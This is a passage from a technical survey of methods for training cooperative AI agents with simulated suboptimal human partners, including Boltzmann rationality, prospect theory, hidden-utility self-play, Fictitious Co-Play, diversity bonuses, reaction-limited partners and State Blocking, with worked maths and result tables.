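This simplified example makes the model look better than it is, because $J$ adds up the points a habit loses over a whole game. If choosing tomatoes loses 2 points on each of ten occasions, the habit loses 20 points in total, and the odds of drawing it fall to about 2 in a billion. The model could still recognise a tomato cook from her play, since no other habit would fit, but a training pool drawn at random from the model would almost never contain her. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model assumes people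 are close to optimal and may do badly with someone who is not.

Overcooked has far too many possible policies for an exact calculation, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that receives the state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list produces a different policy, and they train the network to produce policies that score well and differ from one another. Another setting makes most of the policies nearly deterministic, so that a simulated person tends to repeat her action when she returns to a state. To predict a real person's moves, they sampled 50,000 policies, recorded a game with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

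The predictions were tested on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The model's only human data came from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. It predicted the next action nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had been trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

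Part of that gap came from pauses, which make up most of the recorded human actions. Boltzmann rationality predicted better once the researchers excluded pauses, but still not as well as the other two models. A model that used no information about the task's score had seemed to predict about as well as the policy distribution, but the same check showed that it did so mostly by predicting that the person would stand still. So knowing what people are trying to achieve helps predict their moves, provided the model also allows for habits.

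Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents with partners drawn from each model and tested them with human proxies in the three kitchens. Agents trained with the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those trained with Boltzmann-rational partners, and came close to a human-aware agent whose training required recorded human games. Surprisingly, giving the agent a memory of its partner's earlier moves made little difference. The researchers suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. Alternatively, the varied partners may mainly have taught the agent to cope with more situations, as varied starting positions did for Gessler and colleagues, without teaching it to tell one partner from another. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

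### Misjudged risks

People also depart from the best choice in a predictable direction when outcomes are uncertain. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, model this with cumulative prospect theory, a theory of choice from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward $R$ with a felt value $v(R)$, and each probability $p$ with a perceived weight $w(p)$:

$$v(R)=\begin{cases}R^{\rho} & \text{if } R\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\rho} & \text{if } R<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}}.$$

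An exponent $\rho$ below 1 shrinks the difference between large rewards, and a $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains. With $\eta$ below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. (The full model allows separate exponents for gains and losses, and with several outcomes it applies $w$ to the chance of doing at least as well, or as badly, as each one.) Adding up the weighted values gives the perceived value of an action, $R^{\text{CPT}}(a)$, and the person then chooses with the usual noise:

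$$P(a)\propto\exp\big(\beta R^{\text{CPT}}(a)\big).$$

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) lists typical parameters from earlier studies: $\rho=0.88$, $\lambda=2.25$, and $\eta=0.61$ for gains or 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of about 13%.

Kwon and colleagues tested the risk-aware model with a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points for certain. An unstable one earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time, so it is worth 21 points on average. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person is never more likely to choose the stable tower, whatever the value of $\beta$. Most of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model could reproduce their choices, but the Boltzmann model could not.

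The result depends heavily on how the model is set up. With the typical parameters, and with every reward counted as a gain from zero, the perceived value of the unstable tower is $0.26\times 60.1$, or about 15.7, and that of the stable tower is 14.0, so the model wrongly predicts that a person will choose the unstable one. But if she already thinks of the 20 points as hers, success is a gain of 85 and a collapse is a loss of 20. The gamble then has a perceived value of about −8, and the model predicts that she will refuse it. Neither paper makes this calculation. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to the participants' choices instead of using typical values, and in the online survey they measured accuracy on those same choices. This gives an advantage to models with more parameters, and the researchers warn of overfitting when data are scarce.

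They found better evidence in a maze game, where they fitted both models to the moves of 17 people in one maze and tested them in another. The risk-aware model again explained the moves better. In the second maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Yet 15 of the 17 settled for about 0.9 points rather than take 1.6 with a 5% risk of losing 10, although the riskier option was worth more on average. Overrating small probabilities can explain both choices.

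In a test of whether better predictions make a better partner, ten people built towers with the real robot arm. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noise model, it expected them to choose the unstable tower and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The trial was small, and the two options differed by only one point on average. In a related driving survey, people chose the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart. Risk bias may therefore matter most when the person loses little reward by it, but a robot that predicts the wrong choice can still get in the person's way.

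In Overcooked, the main uncertainty for a person is what the other cook will do. In Counter Circuit, for example, a cautious person might carry an onion all the way round the counter rather than leave it there and hope the agent picks it up. Prospect theory could describe this caution, given an estimate of how much the person trusts the agent. It would not explain the tomato cook in Distant Tomato, who is acting on a preference for tomatoes rather than weighing a risk.

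### Giving the partner a private scoring rule

Yu and colleagues represent such a preference directly. Their hidden-utility game has two reward functions, the task's score $R_t$ and a hidden reward function $R_w$. One player, with policy $\pi_w$, stands for the person and maximises $R_w$. Her partner, with policy $\pi_a$, maximises $R_t$ and cannot see $R_w$. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*)$ from which neither player can gain, by their own measure, by changing policy alone:

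$$J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_w)\ge J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w'\mid R_w)\quad\text{for every }\pi_w',$$

$$J(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\ge J(\pi_a',\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\quad\text{for every }\pi_a'.$$

In Distant Tomato, $R_w$ might reward the person for every tomato that goes into the pot. She then has a reason to keep fetching tomatoes, and so does a partner who wants points. A different $R_w$ could reward dishes on the counters or penalise deliveries. For training, a designer can invent many hidden reward functions, compute the policies they lead to and put those policies in the partner pool.

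This approach depends on how much human behaviour a hidden reward can represent. Yu and colleagues show in a lemma that, for any policy $\pi$, there is a hidden reward function for which the game has an equilibrium with $\pi_w^*=\pi$.

The proof begins with the person's policy and works backwards. It first takes her policy $\pi_w$ as given and lets the partner's policy $\pi_a$ be a best response to it under the task's score. That satisfies the second inequality. The proof then treats the partner as part of the environment. If $\tilde a$ is the partner's action, the person faces a one-player problem in which the next state follows

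$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}P(s'\mid s,a,\tilde a)\,\pi_a(\tilde a\mid s).$$

It remains to find a reward for which $\pi_w$ is the best policy in that one-player problem. For this step, the proof adds an entropy bonus to each player's objective, a small reward for being unpredictable, with weight $\alpha$. The best policy then takes the form

$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

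This is Boltzmann rationality with $\beta=1/\alpha$, except that $Q$ now measures the person's private reward. Taking logarithms turns a known policy into a reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already proved the one-player version, and in a form close to theirs the result is

$$R_w(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_w(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

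The first term gives a higher reward to actions the person takes more often. The other two terms compensate for the states each action leads to. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and the designer can choose it freely. Yu and colleagues instead choose the reward for the person's most likely action in each state, which is equivalent.

For a single choice with $\alpha=1$, we can use the formula to reverse the earlier example and infer rewards from choices. If a person picks tomatoes 88% of the time and onions 12%, her hidden reward for a tomato must exceed that for an onion by $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2 points.

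### How much the lemma proves

Without the entropy bonus, the lemma would be almost trivial, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere would fit every person equally well and reveal nothing about any of them. Every policy would earn the person zero, so she could never gain by changing hers, and any policy would be part of an equilibrium as long as the partner responded well to it. Yu and colleagues don't raise this objection, but it follows directly from their two inequalities, which contain no entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues note the same difficulty for one player, where a constant reward makes all actions optimal.

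The bonus makes the lemma non-trivial. A person whose hidden reward is zero now does best by acting completely at random. The reward in the formula makes a person's actual policy the only best reply to her partner. The tomato cook therefore needs a hidden reward that favours tomatoes.

However, the logarithm is infinite for an action with probability zero, so Cao and colleagues state their theorem only for policies that give every action a positive probability. Representing a cook who never touches an onion would require an infinite penalty for touching one, but Yu and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded. In practice, an approximation is enough. If the cook picks an onion once in a thousand choices, she can be represented with a reward difference of $\ln 999$, about 7 points with $\alpha=1$.

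The lemma holds for every policy that meets this condition, so it covers clumsy people as well as opinionated ones. Even someone who presses keys at random has a hidden reward, which is constant. The hidden reward therefore describes what a person does, which need not match what she wants. The difference doesn't matter while she stays in one kitchen, but it could in a new one. Someone who avoids onions because she dislikes them may keep avoiding them there, while someone who avoids them because the onion dispenser is hard to reach may not.

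Observing a person's behavior often isn't enough to determine her reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) restate the full set of rewards that fit a given policy, which contains one for every choice of the function $V$. All of them fit because the $V$ terms cancel over time. The person gains $V(s)$ in the present state and loses $\gamma V(s')$ for the next, where she gains it back, so her total changes only by an amount fixed at the start. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward can also take any value in situations that never arise under her policy. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, but an agent that meets a stranger in only one environment can't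 do this.

### From one person to a population

The lemma concerns a single policy, but the agent has to do well on average over all the people it might meet. By Yu and colleagues' theorem, for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distribution $P_R$ over hidden reward functions such that an agent that plays best with the resulting partners is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average performance with the real population $P_H$.

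The proof replaces the infinitely many possible human policies with a finite set. It rounds every action probability to a multiple of $1/K$ for some large number $K$, which changes no probability by more than $\delta=|\mathcal{A}|/K$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, the agent's expected return with the rounded person differs from its return with the real one by at most

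$$\frac{2\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Next, the proof uses the lemma to assign each rounded policy a hidden reward, and the free choice in the formula allows these rewards to be distinct. It then sets the probability of each reward to the share of people whose policy rounds to the corresponding rounded policy. Training with partners drawn from this distribution is therefore equivalent to training with the rounded population. The rounding error can reduce the agent's performance twice, once when the agent is chosen and once when it meets real people. The total loss is at most $4\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and a large enough $K$ brings it below $\varepsilon$.

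This argument proves existence but doesn't give a practical method. With Overcooked's six actions and 20-point soups, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of one soup, $K$ has to be at least 240,000. The grid then has hundreds of thousands of steps for each action in each state, and it contains far too many policies to enumerate.

A more serious limitation is that the proof builds $P_R$ from $P_H$, the unknown distribution of human policies. It guarantees that the right mixture of hidden rewards exists, but a designer can't use it to find out which biases people have or how common each one is. If the designer fills the pool with partners that love tomatoes but real people prefer to line up dishes, the theorem does not help.

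Yu and colleagues hope that hidden rewards are easier to guess than policies, because a few features, such as which items a person likes to handle, may describe most human preferences. This is plausible, but the lemma's proof doesn't use this assumption. The reward in the lemma can have a separate value for every action in every state, so it is no simpler than the policy it represents. If a designer restricts the rewards to a few features, the lemma no longer guarantees that every policy can be represented. For instance, a reward that counts only handled items and delivered soups has no term for a preference for walking anticlockwise.

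The theorem also allows the equilibrium for each hidden reward to be chosen, which isn't possible in a training run. For example, if two players score only when they cook the same soup, "both onion" and "both tomato" are both equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. A suitable hidden reward therefore doesn't ensure that training will find the intended partner.

Both results also apply only to partners who do not adapt. The person's policy depends only on the current state of the kitchen, so she can react to where the agent is standing but not to what it did a minute ago. The model therefore excludes someone who gives up on tomatoes after the agent spoils two soups, and anyone who learns the agent's habits, as people in Carroll and colleagues' trial did. Including the history of the game in the state would cover such people in principle, but would multiply an already enormous number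 of states.

### What an agent can gain by expecting bias

An invented numerical example illustrates the earlier inequality for when watching a partner is worthwhile. In each round, two players choose a soup without seeing the other's choice. They earn 20 points if both choose onion, 12 if both choose tomato, and nothing if their choices differ. A share $q$ of people always choose tomato and the rest always choose onion.

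An agent that always chooses onion earns $20(1-q)$ per round on average. An agent that recognises its partner's type in time, from her behaviour before the round, earns

$$20(1-q)+12q.$$

If one person in five is a tomato cook, the first agent averages 16 points and the second 18.4.

However, the agent has to recognise its partner's type reliably. If it misjudges either type with probability $e$, it chooses the wrong soup and earns nothing in those rounds, so its average at $q=0.2$ falls to $18.4(1-e)$. If it misjudges more than about 13% of its partners, it would do better to always choose onion. Over a long game, it could correct an early misjudgement, so this threshold would be higher.

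Now suppose that everyone has the same one-in-five chance of choosing tomato in each round, as under Boltzmann rationality. The onion agent still averages 16 points, but it cannot score higher by watching its partner, because her earlier choices do not predict her next one. Both populations choose tomato equally often, so a designer who matched only how often people make mistakes could train an agent that never learns to notice a tomato cook.

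## Training with partners who are unskilled, slow or obstructive

A designer can also fill a partner pool without a formula for human error. An agent trained by self-play plays badly for a long time at first, and copies saved during that period can serve as unskilled partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which failed with the tomato cook in Distant Tomato, uses such copies. Other methods slow their partners' reactions or make the partners avoid certain situations.

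### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) build the pool of partners before training the adaptive agent. They train 32 agents by self-play, in runs that differ only in the neural networks' random starting weights. Agents from different runs never meet, so each run can settle on its own conventions, such as which way to walk round Coordination Ring.

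Each run lasts a billion time steps, and the training program saves a copy of the agent every 10 million steps. The researchers keep three copies from each run: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score. Across all runs, this gives a pool of 96 partners. The weaker partners need no extra training, because every run already produces them.

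The program then freezes the partners, so that they stop learning, and trains a new agent with them. It draws one partner at random for each game, and the agent learns to maximise its average return over the pool:

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{96}J(\pi_A,\pi_i).$$

The partners are frozen, so only the agent can adjust. If they kept learning, they and the agent could develop a private convention together. The agent's network has a memory, which lets it adjust during a game.

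Copies saved early in training can stand for unskilled people because reinforcement learning improves a policy gradually. An untrained network acts more or less at random, so it gets in the agent's way and contributes almost nothing. A half-trained one makes only half as many soups as it will later. Training with both rewards an agent for learning when to do most of the work itself and how to get around a partner who is in the way. Strouse and colleagues also observed that people move much less than trained agents do, so an agent that has practised only with fully trained partners is unprepared for one who stands still.

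To measure how much the weaker copies matter, the researchers trained other agents with only the fully trained copies. In one version, they also gave some of the partners' networks a memory and made some larger than others. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 time steps across the five original kitchens.

| Test partner | Pool with all three copies | Fully trained copies only | Fully trained copies with varied networks |
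|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varying the partners' skill helped more than adding training runs. An agent trained with three copies from each of only four runs delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained with 32 experts. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 barely improved the score.

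The experiment does not show why the weaker copies help. The agent may have learned to allow for unskilled partners, or the weaker copies may have exposed it to more of the unfamiliar states that Gessler and colleagues blame for most failures in Overcooked. The table also doesn't show whether the weaker copies help with skilled strangers, because two thirds of the mixed-skill test partners were untrained or half-trained.

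None of the 96 partners has a goal that competes with the task's score. Training rewards them for delivering soups and gives a small bonus for each ingredient they put in a pot, which helps them learn the early steps. The untrained copies have not learned to pursue anything. A half-trained copy may have a systematic habit, such as filling pots and ignoring finished soups, but further training would tend to remove any habit that lowers the score, whereas practice would not stop the woman in Distant Tomato from preferring tomatoes.

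Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently. Their experiments could not show this problem with soups because their version of the kitchens has only tomatoes.

### Rewarding partners for being different

In Fictitious Co-Play, the differences between fully trained partners arise by chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward them directly. If $\bar\pi$ is the average of all the policies in the pool, each partner trains on the reward

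$$R(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s),$$

which pays extra for actions that the pool as a whole rarely takes. When the adaptive agent trains with the finished pool, it meets the partners with whom it scores worst more often than the others.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare whole games instead of single actions. They add a bonus based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is large when you can tell from the record of a game which member of the pool played it. In Hanabi, this bonus raised the cross-play score of an agent trained with a pool of Other-Play agents from 23.66 to 24.09.

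A partner can earn either bonus through differences that don't matter to a teammate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that Trajectory Diversity and similar methods count two cooks as different when they do the same job but walk different routes, because the measure doesn't account for the task's reward.

Another weakness of the entropy bonus is that a cook can earn it by acting at random. In Counter Circuit, the two largest bonuses that Zhao and colleagues tried raised the pool's entropy to 1.791, almost the maximum for six actions ($\ln 6\approx 1.792$). Five cooks who each had a different fixed habit could reach at most $\ln 5\approx 1.609$, so individual cooks must have been acting partly at random. Zhao and colleagues want each cook to be somewhat random, but an agent can't learn to recognise a partner's habits from random moves.

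Both methods also reward the partners for the task's score during training. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) gives the full objective of Trajectory Diversity, which includes the return of every member of the pool. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a partner with a habit that loses many points, unless the designer makes the bonus very large.

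### Partners with human reaction times

A half-trained network plays badly because it hasn't finished learning, whereas a person may know what to do and still act too late. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) therefore limit how quickly their partner agents can react and how much they can perceive, then train them to score as well as they can within those limits.

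The experiments use Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft falls from the top of the screen and has to land gently between two flags. The adaptive agent fires the main engine to slow the fall, and its partner fires the side thrusters to control tilt and sideways movement. Neither can land the craft alone, and both receive the same score.

Each game runs at 50 frames per second. Simmons and colleagues impose three delays on a partner, with ranges based on research into human reactions.

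| Delay | Average for a given partner | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 80–110 ms | The partner sees the game as it was this long ago |
| Motor | 60–80 ms | A decision takes this long to reach the thruster |
| Recovery | 120–150 ms | The partner must wait this long after one action before starting another |

Each partner has its own average for each delay. Like human reaction times, the actual delays vary from one key press to the next and are occasionally much longer than average. Releasing a key does not trigger new delays, but every action must last at least 80 ms.

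The partners also overlook small changes. Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed proportion of what she is looking at. For example, someone who notices a 10% change in speed would notice a fast craft slowing from 100 to 90 but not from 100 to 95. Simmons and colleagues apply this rule to the craft's horizontal and vertical speeds and its tilt. If $v_{\text{last}}$ and $\theta_{\text{last}}$ are the speed and tilt that the partner last noticed, the smallest changes it can notice are

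$$\max\big(0.02,\;w_v|v_{\text{last}}|\big)\quad\text{and}\quad w_\theta\big(|\theta_{\text{last}}|+1\big).$$

Here $w_v$ is between 7% and 11%, and $w_\theta$ is between 4.5% and 8%. The 0.02 and the added 1 prevent the partner from noticing changes too small for a person to notice when the craft is nearly still or level. People judge angles better near the vertical and horizontal, so the program halves the tilt threshold within 10 degrees of those directions and quarters it within 2 degrees. The smallest change that a partner in the middle of the range notices is about 1 degree when the craft is almost level and about 5 degrees when it is tilted by 20 degrees.

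The partner always compares a new value with the last one they noticed, so they eventually notice a slow drift. One random number sets both $w_v$ and $w_\theta$, so a partner who judges speed well also judges tilt well. The partner still receives the craft's exact turning rate and could use it to work out the tilt, so the limits are incomplete, as Simmons and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers train 45 such partners, each with different limits. Each partner first learns to fly the craft alone, using both controls, and never practises with a teammate. The researchers then stop training it and use only its side-thruster moves, while the adaptive agent learns to operate the main engine. The agent already knows how to fly, and it meets a randomly chosen partner in each game. It can see which side thruster fired in the previous frame. The partner sees how the craft moves but not what the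 main engine is doing, so it resembles a person concentrating on her own controls.

For comparison, Simmons and colleagues also trained agents with Fictitious Co-Play, but had to leave out the untrained copies. They used copies from 33%, 66% and 100% of the way to each run's best performance. In Lunar Lander, if the side thrusters fire at random, the craft crashes whatever the main engine does, so the agent learns nothing. Untrained partners may therefore have been useful in Strouse and colleagues' kitchens only because a good cook can make up for a useless one in most of them.

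### How closely the slowed partners resemble people

Simmons and colleagues ran a small pilot to check whether their limits produce human-like play. Twenty people from their department and other colleagues, all new to the game, each played ten games alone. The 45 constrained partners and 45 agents without limits also played alone, from the same ten starting positions. The researchers compared 22 features of their play, including how long they held each key, how the craft descended and how the game ended.

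They summarised the comparison with the energy distance,

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are players drawn at random from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. It measures how much the groups differ after allowing for the differences within each group, and is zero only if the groups play identically.

The constrained partners' distance from the people was 4.12, compared with 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into two random groups of ten and found a distance of 1.19 between the groups, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 3.03. The constrained partners therefore played more like people than the unconstrained agents did, but they were still statistically distinguishable from people.

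Some of the improvement follows directly from the limits. People held a side-thruster key for 299 ms on average, constrained partners for 280 ms and unconstrained agents for 47 ms. A rule that every action must last at least 80 ms is bound to bring the agents' average closer to the human one. The constrained partners' scores are better evidence that they play more like people, because no rule sets the scores. People averaged 77 points, constrained partners 109 and unconstrained agents 286.

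Simmons and colleagues compared each feature by its average, by the distance between the groups' distributions and by how much the distributions overlapped. On five features, the unconstrained agents were closer to people by all three measures.

| Feature | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with the side thrusters off | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Share of time with neither control in use | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
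| Unpredictability of side-thruster use (entropy in bits) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.07 |
| Imbalance between left and right | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |

The imbalance between left and right matters most for biased partners, because people tended to favour one side and an agent could learn to expect this consistent habit. The constrained partners favoured one side less than the unconstrained agents did, so slow reactions and poor perception did not reproduce the habit.

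It is also surprising that the slowed partners responded to tilts faster than the unconstrained agents. Their average response time of 131 ms was even shorter than their processing and motor delays, which together averaged at least 140 ms, so they must often have started a correction before the craft reached the angle at which the researchers began timing. People took more than twice as long, perhaps because beginners need time to decide which key to press, while a fully trained partner has already learned this.

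The people's scores also varied much more than those of the constrained partners meant to represent them. The standard deviations were 211 and 50, so the pool probably has no partner as bad as the worst of the 20 people. The pilot measured only solo play, and people may behave differently when someone else controls the main engine. In cross-play, agents trained with the constrained partners did about as well as those trained with Fictitious Co-Play. Simmons and colleagues have not yet run their planned trial of these agents with people.

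### State Blocking

One way to make a partner suboptimal without giving it random moves is to slow its reactions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses another, penalising the partner for entering certain "blocked" states so that it has to find a different way to do the task. Despite the name, the partner doesn't try to block the agent, though it may get in the agent's way by taking an unexpected route.

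In one example, four agents start at the centre of a grid and each has to reach a different goal. Agents trained by self-play learn one of the 24 ways to divide the goals, and fail with partners who learned another. If a partner loses points for going to the goal on the left, it learns to go to a different one, and the others have to divide the remaining goals differently. Penalising different states therefore produces partners with different conventions.

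If $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states, the simplest version of the partner's reward is

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}\in\tilde S].$$

The last term subtracts $\alpha$ points whenever the partner enters a blocked state. In Overcooked, a state describes the whole kitchen, so the exact same state may rarely occur again. The researchers therefore penalise similar states too:

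$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s\in\tilde S}\frac{1}{\|s_{t+1}-\tilde s\|+\epsilon}.$$

The penalty grows as the game approaches a blocked state. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neural network encodes each state of the kitchen as a list of numbers, which the program uses to measure how similar two states are.

Training repeats four steps:

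1. The program draws one or more blocked states from those that the agents have reached in earlier games.
2. An avoiding partner, which can see the list of blocked states, plays with a copy of itself and learns to maximise the penalised reward $\tilde R$.
3. The adaptive agent, which cannot see the list, plays for the task's normal reward $R$. Half the time it plays with a copy of itself, and half the time with the avoiding partner.
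4. The program updates its estimate of how much each blocked state costs and stores the newly visited states.

A single network plays all the avoiding partners, because its behaviour changes with the list it receives. If $\tilde\pi_{\tilde S}$ is its policy when the states in $\tilde S$ are blocked, the adaptive agent's objective is to maximise

$$\tfrac12 J(\pi_A,\pi_A)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde S}\big[J(\pi_A,\tilde\pi_{\tilde S})\big].$$

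The designer doesn't have to list the mistakes that people make, because the blocked states come from the agents' own games. But some states are essential. If a partner avoids every state in which a cook picks up a plate, it can't deliver soup, and an agent may learn little from playing with it. The program therefore estimates how much return the partner loses when a state $\tilde s$ is blocked, and calls this loss $\Delta V(\tilde s)$. It then draws blocked states with probability

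$$P(\tilde s)\propto\exp\big(-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s)\big).$$

At the start of training, $\beta$ is 0 and every state is equally likely to be chosen. By the end, $\beta$ has risen to 1, and a state that lowers the score by 3 points more than another is only about 5% as likely to be chosen. State Blocking thus gradually removes the least capable partners, whereas an agent in Fictitious Co-Play continues to play with untrained partners in about a third of its games.

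The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the average cross-play score over the five original kitchens.

| Version | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 279 |
| All blocked states equally likely | 239 |
| No prediction of the partner's next action | 226 |
| Penalty only for exact blocked states | 223 |
| No games with copies of the agent | 145 |
| No games with avoiding partners | 126 |

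The avoiding partners clearly matter, but they are not the only source of improvement. As in E3T, the agent also learns to predict its partner's next action, and its partners make some random moves. Removing the prediction lowered the average more than drawing blocked states evenly did, although the researchers describe its contribution as small. The researchers also used cross-play scores to tune the penalty size and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, which makes State Blocking look somewhat better in comparisons with less carefully tuned methods.

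### Which people the pools leave out

Each method gives the agent practice with a different set of people, so a designer who uses only one makes a strong assumption about who the agent will meet.

| Method | Assumption about people | People the pool represents poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | They differ mainly in skill and convention | People who know the task well but react slowly, or who want something other than points |
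| Maximum Entropy Population training and Trajectory Diversity | Their habits are among the many ways to score well | People with a consistent habit that costs many points |
| Constrained partners | They do as well as their reactions and perception allow | Beginners who don't yet know what to do, and people with strong habits or preferences |
| State Blocking | They use workable alternatives to the best play | People who react slowly or cannot do an essential step |

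A designer could combine some of these pools. For instance, a copy of a constrained partner saved early in training would be both slow and unskilled. The designer would still have to decide how often the agent meets each kind of partner. Fictitious Co-Play uses equal numbers of untrained, half-trained and fully trained partners because the researchers saved one of each per training run. They did not base these proportions on how common each skill level is among people.

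The pools also contain no partner that deliberately tries to make the agent fail. An untrained cook may stand in a corridor, but it will probably wander off. A person who obstructs the agent on purpose, as some apparently did in Carroll and colleagues' trial, will stay there as long as this hinders the agent, and may follow the agent when it chooses another route. These methods also don't let a partner's skill improve during a game, as a real beginner's may.

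State Blocking comes closest to representing the woman in Distant Tomato. Its penalised reward is a kind of hidden reward function. If the program blocked states with onions in the pot, and the penalty outweighed the points lost by walking to the tomatoes, the partner would cook tomato soup. The experiments don't test this, because the five original kitchens have only one ingredient.

Even then, the avoiding partner would have trained only with a copy that shared its dislike of onions, never with someone who kept adding them to the pot, so its reaction to an unhelpful agent might be quite unlike hers. In Yu and colleagues' hidden-utility game, the other player wants points, so a partner who prefers tomatoes has to learn what to do when that player brings an onion.

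## Training with partners who have hidden preferences

Yu and colleagues turned their hidden-utility game into a training method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Their theorem doesn't specify which hidden rewards to use, so they list events that can happen in a kitchen, give each a random number of points, and train a partner to collect those points. The adaptive agent then has to learn to work with this partner, which may want tomato soup, dishes, or something that adds nothing to the game's score.

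### Drawing a preference at random

In this method, a hidden reward is a weighted count of events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2).$$

Here $\phi_k$ is 1 if event $k$ happens when the two cooks take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is the number of points the partner receives for that event, and it can be negative. For each new partner, the program draws every weight at random from a short list of values. The onion kitchens in the table are Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

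| Event | Possible weights, onion kitchens | Possible weights, Distant Tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | – | 0, 10, 20 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a soup | −10, 0, 10 | −5, 0, 5 |
| Putting an onion in the pot | −10, 0, 10 | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting a tomato in the pot | – | −10, 0, 10 |
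| Adding an ingredient that still allows a soup worth points | – | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that keeps the pot's highest possible value | – | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that makes the soup worthless | – | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |
| The task's own score (a multiplier) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

These lists allow 216 combinations in the onion kitchens and 34,992 in Distant Tomato. In half of them, the multiplier in the last row is 0, so the partner has no interest in the score itself. Some combinations describe recognisable people, such as a cook who likes handling tomatoes and avoids onions. Others describe a nuisance, such as a partner in Distant Tomato that earns 10 points each time it ruins a soup. This partner is more obstructive than any described so far.

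After the program draws the weights, two networks learn together in the same kitchen. The biased partner maximises $R_w$, and a companion maximises the task's score. A partner that favours tomatoes probably encounters the wrong ingredient mostly early in training, because the companion scores more once it learns to bring tomatoes too. When training ends, only the biased partner can enter the pool.

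### Dropping near-duplicates

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour. Yu and colleagues therefore train 36 biased partners and keep the 18 that differ most in what they do. They play each partner $i$ with its companion and record its expected event counts, where $EC_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times that event $k$ happens in a game. The diversity of a set $S$ of partners is

$$ED(S)=\sum_{i,j\in S}\sum_k c_k\,\big|EC_k^{(i)}-EC_k^{(j)}\big|,\qquad c_k=\frac{1}{\max_i EC_k^{(i)}}.$$

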